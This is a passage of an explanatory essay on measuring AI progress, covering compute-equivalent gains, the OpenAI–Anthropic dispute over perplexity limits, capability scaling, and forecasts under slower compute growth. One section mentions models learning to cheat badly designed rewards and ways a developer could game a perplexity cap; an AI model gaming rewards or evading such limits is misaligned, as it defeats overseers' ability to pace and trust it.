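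Suppose an old method gains 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute, a new one gains 15, and the two are equally good at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the new method has gained 30 points. The old one would need 10^23 FLOP to gain as much, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10×. At 10^24 FLOP, the new method has gained 60 points and the old one would need 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 100×, even though nobody has improved the method in between. If training compute grows 5× a year, this one invention yields about 2.2× of apparent algorithmic progress every year. If compute growth drops to 2.5× a year, it yields about 1.6×.

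Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew from 6.3× to 26× as compute rose thirtyfold. Training a model to reason may also help more capable models more. It would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, but it greatly improved models at the level of GPT-4.

Reasoning training also shows how much the multiplier depends on the test. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was probably GPT-4o with extra training on solving problems step by step, which probably added less than 20% to its training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve to earlier GPT models' scores on a set of hard science questions against their pretraining compute, and estimated from it that reaching o1's score would have taken about nine times the compute GPT-4o had used. Two mathematics tests and a comparison of two Claude models also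 gave gains of around 10×, with a wide margin of error.

For personal writing and editing, however, OpenAI found that an early version of o1 was hardly better than GPT-4o, so the gain there was close to 1×. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A single value of A averages over these differences, so it depends on which tests are included.

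Training also accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer immediately or generate reasoning first, which produces 10 to 20 times as much text. The comparison with its predecessor suggests that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, or roughly 3× each if the total was 10×. The usual accounting includes both in A, as if both came from using compute more efficiently, but the developer pays for the longer reasoning again with every question. A shortage of chips for running models would therefore reduce this part of A, even if the algorithms stayed the same.

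Tools cause a similar problem. A model with a search engine can look up yesterday's football results, which no amount of training on older text could have taught it. There is therefore no compute figure for the old method to put into the ratio, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

A new paradigm in AI might raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Davidson's exchange rate between 2020 and 2025 software works only if the older software could match the newer software's performance by using more compute. For very large gains, it may not be able to. The equivalent training run might need far more text than exists, and filling the gap with machine-written text would change the method being measured. One can still call a new paradigm a huge increase in effective compute, but this is only another way of saying that the new models are much better. It no longer helps predict how much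 better they will be. The alternative is to start a new curve with the new methods as the reference, and accept that effective compute before and after the change is not on the same scale.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids estimating A and C separately. As a language model reads a text it has not seen before, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, while 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

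If methods stay fixed, loss falls predictably as training compute rises. A lower loss on the same text therefore indicates more effective compute in pretraining, whether the improvement came from chips, better methods, or both.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's own measurements on its internal code, where GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and the later stages mostly draw them out.

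Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool. But loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

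| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose 22 points while loss hardly changed. At the rough rate of 15 points per order of magnitude, and if the two indexes have similar scales, that gain is equivalent to about 30 times as much effective compute, almost none of which shows up in perplexity. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

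The table also partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses reasoning, an omission that matters more in some periods than in others. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress came from later training. Loss then fell steeply in 2026. Anthropic's unreleased model from November also combines a much lower loss with a clear jump in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This does not prove that lower loss caused the new abilities, because laboratories were improving everything else at the same time.

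Comparing laboratories is harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their loss levels. Each company tests on its own text and may divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a change in how a company divides text can hide an improvement or create a false one. Some readers suspect that this has distorted OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Comparison is possible when companies cooperate. For example, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

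Kaplan also objected that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also think it plausible that further reinforcement learning alone could turn current pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research.

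They still favour a limit, but would prefer one that also restricted research on better algorithms. A cap on perplexity limits the effective compute that laboratories put into pretraining, but their researchers can keep finding better methods. The unused improvements would pile up, and a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once.

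## How much capability a tenfold increase buys, and why progress looks fast or slow

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, falls smoothly as effective compute grows. Most customers care more about what a model can do for them, and its usefulness could rise steadily, suddenly or hardly at all as perplexity falls. How much a compute slowdown would matter therefore depends on how much capability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

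### From effective compute to capability

One candidate for the relation is a power law, which Whitfill and colleagues use for the time horizon, Y:

**log Y = α + γ log E**

Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, 10^γ. In the worked example, where growth in effective compute slows from 1.18 to 0.88 orders of magnitude a year, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would double every eight.

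An index such as the ECI seems instead to follow the straight line used earlier to measure algorithmic progress, index = a + b log E, so each order of magnitude adds the same number of points. That looks like much weaker growth than a power law, but Ho and colleagues found that the two fit together. They took models that had both a score on their capability scale and a time horizon from METR, fitted a line to about 60% of them and checked it against the rest. The fit was good (an R² of 0.85), and it gives the time horizon in minutes as

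**Y = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. A straight line on the index is therefore equivalent to a power law for the time horizon, although on a chart the index rises gently and the time horizon in minutes rises steeply.

Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168, the average slope of capability against ln(training compute), gives a γ of about 0.62, so each tenfold increase in training compute roughly quadruples the time horizon, which is two doublings. The rules of thumb for the ECI, 15 points per tenfold increase in compute and 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, imply three doublings.

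A single test behaves differently because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. Ho and colleagues model it as an S-curve:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))**

The score is 50% when the model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and s sets how steep the curve is. When a test is far too hard for current models, extra capability barely raises the score. The same gain raises it a lot when the score is near 50%, but only a little near the top.

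The time horizon might also grow faster than a power law. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, assumes that each doubling gets easier. The reasoning is that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. In a simple version, the first doubling takes x orders of magnitude and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, so that n doublings take

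**x × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)**

If x is 0.5 and r is 0.9, infinitely many doublings take only 5 orders of magnitude.

| Measure | After a year at 1.18 OOMs | After a year at 0.88 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 15 points per OOM | 17.7 points higher | 13.2 points higher |
| Time horizon, power law | 5.1× as long | 3.4× as long |
| Test score, starting from 12% | 50% | 38% |
| Time horizon, each doubling 10% easier | 5.9× as long | 3.6× as long |

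*Illustrative figures. Both time horizons start at half an OOM per doubling.*

With a power law, a straight line or an S-curve, the slowdown makes every milestone take 34% longer to reach. If each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, growth recovers. In this example, the time horizon was doubling at a rate of 2.4 times a year before the slowdown. It doubles 1.8 times in the first slow year, 2.3 times in the second and 3.0 times in the third. By the third year, capability would be growing faster than before the slowdown, even with effective compute still growing at the lower rate. Each milestone would still come later than it would have without the slowdown.

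The argument for easier doublings shows that the trend must bend upwards at some point if AI is to surpass humans at tasks of every length, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun. Across the models that Whitfill and colleagues compared, the trend bent slightly downwards. Assuming that doublings get easier makes a large difference to forecasts. With that assumption, the AI Futures Project's model put the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff, in about 2032. A reader who switched the assumption off got 2042.

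### Greenblatt's price for an order of magnitude

Neither an index nor a time horizon gives much idea of what a better model would be like as a colleague. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to express an order of magnitude in human terms, for the period after AI has fully automated AI research. Better algorithms can make a model cheaper, faster or smarter, and developers can choose the mix. Greenblatt guesses that one order of magnitude could buy all of the following at once:

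- 3× as many copies of the model
- 1.25× the speed
- either a 20× better rank among human professionals or about 1.2 standard deviations more ability

Improving a model's rank 20× would take it from the level of the 2,000th best software engineer to that of the 100th. Once a model ranks first, the scale continues with imaginary people, so a further 20× would make it as good as the best engineer from twenty Earths.

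Measuring capability in standard deviations gives different results from measuring it by rank. In a profession of 2 million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th. The rank is about 50,000th at two standard deviations, 2,700th at three and 63rd at four. Someone at five would be slightly better than anyone in the profession. Gaining 1.2 standard deviations improves a median professional's rank only about fourfold, but improves the 2,700th best professional's rank about a hundredfold. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall. He thinks they may predict progress that is too fast around the level of the best humans, where rank may work better, but that rank predicts progress that is too slow beyond that level.

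| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | 2–4 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2–6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam, for an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates the gap in effective compute between the two models at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Each model in OpenAI's reasoning series was about one standard deviation better than the last at both competitive programming and a school mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar step from o1-preview to o1.

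AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. It gained perhaps 1.9 standard deviations for less than 3× the compute, or about 4 per order of magnitude. Greenblatt distrusts the figure because comparing two moments within one run can overstate progress, and a later, larger version seems to have needed more compute to cross the same range. He also suspects that the gain would be closer to 1 if the program could not search possible moves during play. The brain comparison is even weaker evidence because it extrapolates to a tenfold difference from people whose brains differ by about 12%.

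The most relevant evidence, from language models, points to 1 rather than 1.2. It comes from exams and contests with clear answers, so it may overstate the gain in other professional work. Greenblatt calls the whole exercise speculative. He expects an AI's skills to be far more uneven than a human expert's, and thinks returns might diminish sharply just beyond the human range. He sees no sign of sharply diminishing returns within that range in AI research, where the best researchers seem to be much better than the median.

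Greenblatt later clarified that his estimate is for an order of magnitude gained from better algorithms, not from more chips. Researchers often find improvements that only cut costs or only raise speed, so developers give up little ability by also pursuing lower costs and higher speed. If they focused entirely on ability, they might gain only 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. Greenblatt had also raised his estimate because it applies after full automation, and reaching that point would itself be a sign of high returns. He thinks the gain is probably substantially lower for current models.

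Even at 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude, the slowdown in the worked example would be noticeable. A model that starts at the level of the 2,700th best professional would reach about 30th place after a year at the faster pace and about 100th at the slower one.

Greenblatt's median guess is that AI would gain six orders of magnitude in the first year after it fully automates AI research. The year might start with 20,000 copies, each thinking at 50× human speed. By the end, there would be 20 million copies at 200× speed, doing as much thinking as 4 billion people, and each copy would be about 6 standard deviations above the best humans.

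### Ord's case for diminishing returns

Each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by about one standard deviation, but at recent prices it costs about six times as much as the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI's steady gains have come from exponentially growing inputs, and that this growth cannot continue. In the best-known scaling law, the error in predicting text is proportional to compute^(−0.05), so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that developers have done this once. A second halving would take another million-fold increase, and a third is probably out of reach.

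In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that companies will find it harder to pay for the next step in scaling. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will break. Pretraining is running short of good text. Reinforcement learning could grow perhaps tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again. Ord expects scaling to become about half as important to progress as it has been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027, unless someone finds a new way to turn compute into capability.

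This is compatible with the power law and the straight line, both of which already require exponentially growing inputs. The disagreement is about whether the gains are worth their rising price, and one reply is that small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

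**H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

H is about 7 at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to see on a test of short questions, but it makes feasible tasks ten times longer.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then fed them one word at a time and asked for the running total. Almost every model got the first step right. The best, Qwen3-32B, still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, but larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, which is worse than the formula assumes. Larger models did too, but models trained to reason did not. In a version where models had to complete many steps in one answer, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

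The formula alone is not enough to answer Ord, however. When mistakes are rare, H is inversely proportional to the error rate. If the error rate per step fell only as slowly as the error in predicting text, ten times the compute would cut it by 11%, and models could complete tasks only 12% longer. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies tasks four times as long. Mistakes on long tasks must therefore be falling much faster than the average error in predicting text, much of which comes from words that nobody could predict. Ord's million-fold figure is correct for text prediction, but it is a poor guide to gains in useful work.

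Another reply is that customers may pay much more for a slightly better model. OpenAI has published graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year. Ben West raised these graphs in the discussion with Ord and asked whether the value of models might be growing exponentially too. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, but West thought this too simple. Ord doubted that more compute had caused the revenue. It would be a strange coincidence if the two stayed exactly proportional while customers, competitors and training methods all changed, and revenue more likely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

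Even a constant wage does not prove Ord right. Effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude makes the tasks a model can complete four times as long, so task length grows about fivefold a year. The cost of the largest training runs has risen more slowly, by 3.5× a year, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. But this comparison leaves out the cost of running the model, which is Ord's other concern.

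Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models think for longer, which users must pay for every time they run the model. He estimated from a chart OpenAI published with o1 that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5–10× a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. The first users would still pay the full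 price, so a new ability may appear on a benchmark a year or two before most people can afford it.

### When usefulness lags behind the score

Usefulness can also rise more slowly than capability. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave realistic tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of whom were given one of 13 language models to use. Having a model more than doubled their earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, but a model with ten times the training compute cut the time taken by only 6.3%. An earlier experiment with 300 translators (Merali, 2024) found a larger effect, with ten times the compute raising speed by 12.3% and earnings per minute by 16.1%.

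If each tenfold increase in compute cuts an assisted worker's time by 6.3%, a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 18%. The same thousandfold increase would make the model's time horizon 64 times as long if each tenfold increase quadruples it.

The quality of the work explains why these figures differ so much. Models working alone produced better output with more compute, but when people worked with them, quality stayed flat, apparently because people stopped once the work was good enough. The benefit was also much smaller on tasks that took several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart and emailing it. Merali's participants could use only a simple chat window, which probably made the better models look less useful than they were. Still, someone who uses AI to polish reports could reasonably believe that progress has almost stopped, while someone who hands over whole projects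 sees rapid progress.

Test scores can overstate usefulness even when the model works alone. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on problems from real software projects. In March 2026 METR's *Notes* reported that the maintainers of those projects would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic checks.

### Why steady growth looks sudden

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

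An S-curve through these two scores shows what the test would have looked like if capability had grown at a constant rate throughout.

| January of | Score on the S-curve | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | – |
| 2025 | 8% | 7 points |
| 2026 | 37% | 29 points |
| 2027 | 80% | 43 points |
| 2028 | 96% | 16 points |

*Apart from the 8%, these are points on a fitted curve, not measured results.*

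Someone who followed only this test would see no progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. An index built from many tests would rise by the same amount each year, because scores on harder tests start to climb as models master the easier ones. People design new tests to be hard for current models, so scores on most of them start near the bottom of the curve and rise steeply later.

The difficulty of a new test is easy to overestimate. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably does this for the newest tests, because hardly any model has scored well on them and the data come from the flat part of the curve. A score of 8% in early 2025 gave little indication that models would answer most of the exam correctly within two years.

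Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen even faster. The index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. A project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so an agent that does nine-tenths of the work well gets no credit, and a small further improvement can turn many failures into successes.

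Customers face a similar threshold. Suppose checking an AI's work costs a fifth of what a human would charge for the project, the AI itself costs almost nothing, and a human redoes every failure. Trying the AI first then saves money only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A 21% success rate saves 1% of the human price and a 41% rate saves 21%, so roughly doubling the success rate makes the saving about twenty times as large. Many customers with similar costs would start using AI at about the same time, and to them it would seem to have suddenly become useful.

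### Releases, hidden models and uneven skills

Developers now release new models so often that each one looks like a small step. Epoch AI counts 13 reasoning models that set a new record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks, with a median gain of 2.2 points. Its 90% range for a single recent model's score spans about 6 points, so the typical gain is too small to tell apart from noise. At 14 points a year, seven releases bring about 2 points each, while a single annual release would bring a much more noticeable jump of 14.

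How much better GPT-5 seemed depended on which model people had used before. It scored only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so people who had been paying for the newest model saw a small improvement. But people who had stayed with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, saw more than a year of progress at once, a gain of 21 points.

In 2023, by contrast, progress looked faster than it was. There was plenty of news, and many developers were catching up, but the best available model hardly improved for almost a year. Epoch AI's data include almost fifty other models from 2023, about one a week, but none beat the GPT-4 released that March. Claude 3 Opus set the next record at the end of February 2024, by only 0.3 points.

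The public also sees models only after a delay, as with the unreleased one on Anthropic's loss curve. A change in this delay alters the apparent speed of progress even if the pace inside the laboratory stays the same, whereas a constant delay would not. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year, and the pace appears to have dropped by a third. If the company then shortens the delay, progress appears to speed up.

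Progress also differs between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves recognising places from images. They found the reverse for Google's Gemini models. Which company seems ahead, and how fast it seems to be improving, could therefore depend on the skill being considered. Ord thinks reinforcement learning has widened the gap between tested and untested skills, because it helps mainly with checkable tasks that companies train heavily. If he is right, benchmarks now overstate progress on other tasks.

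These effects could easily hide a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose models rise from 2% to 12% on a test in the last year of fast growth. If growth in effective compute then slows as in the worked example, the score climbs to 38% the next year and 73% the year after. Annual gains go from 10 points to 26 and then 35, so anyone watching that test would conclude that AI progress had sped up.

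## Why slower compute growth may slow algorithmic progress too

The worked example has so far assumed that algorithms keep improving 3× a year even when compute growth slows, which may be too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training models and comparing the results, which takes chips, and some of the best algorithms show their full advantage only in very large training runs. If these effects are strong enough, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, and capability growth slows by as much as compute growth does.

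### Deriving a proportional slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues derive this result from two equations. One makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute: **Y = F(AC)**. The other describes how research raises algorithmic efficiency, A:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

E is experiment compute, not effective compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling experiment compute doubles dA/dt. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises. The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this form in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy, with researchers as the input instead of compute.

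Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

**growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β**

If experiment compute stopped growing, A would keep rising, but more and more slowly, because the denominator would grow while the numerator stayed the same. For A to grow at a constant rate, E^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. On a logarithmic scale, that means λ times the growth of E equals β times the growth of A, so

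**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

Algorithmic progress moves towards this rate. If algorithms improve faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows, while if they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. In the worked example, A grows 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. If experiment compute grows 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, like training compute, λ/β is 0.68. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated this ratio at about 0.95 from OpenAI's growth since late 2022, counting staff as well as chips.

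The growth of the time horizon is γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the slope of the power law introduced earlier. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a laboratory's training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. Then

**growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute**

If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A forecaster can then apply the past ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth to future compute, without knowing λ, β or γ.

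The model treats experiment compute as the only input to research, a strong assumption that has some basis. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* recounts how Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many ideas that look good in small models and fail in large ones. If that is typical, a laboratory with plenty of clever ideas still needs large tests to find out which work. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over rapid self-improvement.

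### The test on Llama and Qwen

The comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models described earlier tested whether γ is constant. If it is, the lines for the two families should be straight and equally steep, even though the families use different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. METR ran its own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than usual. The Qwen time horizons are estimates from benchmark scores.

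After each line was given its own starting level, a single slope for all the lines accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The extra compute in the larger models went only into bigger networks, whereas the developers of the models behind METR's trend probably increased both network size and the amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

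The test supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Because each family's algorithms stay the same, it provides no evidence on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, and that half of the argument rests on the research equation alone.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings. They added the company's own spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed the price of compute would keep falling at its historical rate, and compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028, then slows.

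AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a task of that length to a new employee's first project. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the time horizon's growth drops to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six. On the long-run trend, AI reaches a given task length at 80% reliability about a year later than at 50%. At a quarter of the old growth rate, that gap becomes about four years, which adds about three years to the delay. This matches the difference between the four-year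 and seven-year delays for one-month tasks.

These dates depend on a spending forecast that is more than a year old. AI labs have usually raised their spending plans since then, and every delay would be shorter if compute growth slowed later than forecast.

### Gains that depend on scale

Algorithmic progress could also slow even if experiments were unaffected, because some of it may come from using existing inventions at larger scale. As noted earlier, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so developers get more out of it when they build larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of past progress came about this way.

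Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Four changes made since 2017 should have raised efficiency 3.55× if their separate gains multiplied, but together they raised it only 1.33×. Even when the researchers included estimates from other work for improvements they could not test, the total efficiency gain at small scale stayed below 100×.

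Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text in order) at a range of sizes. Part of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. With ten times the compute, the rest of the loss fell by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs. This small difference compounds as compute grows, and extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives the Transformer an advantage of about 77×.

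Dividing compute better between a bigger network and more text also helps more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger networks. Hoffmann and others found in 2022 that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. The old advice worked about as well as the new advice at the scales Kaplan had tested, but it wasted more compute as training runs grew.

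| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | yes |
| Better division between network and text | 3.7× | yes |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | assumed not |
| Total | 3,360× | |

*Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues; the factors multiply to the total apart from rounding.*

The Transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else in the estimate, from more than a decade of research, accounts for the remaining 12%.

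The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. They estimate that the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year. They assume a constant 2× gain over an ordinary Transformer of the same size, so efficiency relative to that reference does not grow.

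### If training runs stopped growing

If training runs stayed the same size, old inventions would stop becoming more valuable, and only new ones would raise A. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using the original version of the Gundlach results, which had a higher total. Efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the 155× gain would still have come from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

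New methods might also become harder to find. A laboratory that can only do small runs could easily overlook a method that saves 5% in a small run and 90% in a huge one. Larger runs make the advantage obvious, even to researchers who have not tuned the method well. Forethought argues that limits on the size of training runs would therefore hold back AI for longer than people had thought. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP but also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, the cap alone would slow the fall.

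However, the evidence for such a strong dependence on scale is thin. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight old chips. They extrapolated from runs of up to about 10^18 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% can move the total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Better settings for large LSTMs, which few researchers have looked for, might also narrow the gap.

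The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out later training, including reasoning training. Reasoning training may depend on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before a program can reward it, but nobody has measured how its advantage changes with compute. For the mixture of experts, newer studies suggest that the gain is larger than 2× and grows with compute. One estimate is 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and another is 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Some other improvements, such as filtering poor text out of the training data, seem to help small runs more than large ones.

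Data is the biggest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain and better methods gave a 3.7× gain. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year with no growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the usual estimate of 3× a year.

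This is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress comes almost entirely from larger runs. The figure is rough, though, because small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text. Some of the methods were also meant for much larger models, so tests at this scale could not measure their value. Patel and Han mostly tested better selections from the same web pages, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. A reasonable reading of both studies is that algorithmic progress would continue without larger runs, but perhaps at half its usual pace. Forethought warns that even this may not hold in future, because much larger runs could make new kinds of improvement possible.

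### The worked example with slower algorithms

In the worked example, compute growth drops from 5× to 2.5× a year, or from 0.70 to 0.40 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it drops from 3× to about 1.9× a year, or from 0.48 to 0.27 orders of magnitude.

| Algorithmic progress | Algorithms | Effective compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compute slows | 3× | 15× (1.18 OOMs) | – |
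| Does not depend on compute | 3× | 7.5× (0.88 OOMs) | 26% |
| Half of it depends on compute | 2.4× | 5.9× (0.77 OOMs) | 34% |
| All of it depends on compute | 1.9× | 4.7× (0.67 OOMs) | 43% |

*Growth is per year, after algorithms have fully adjusted.*

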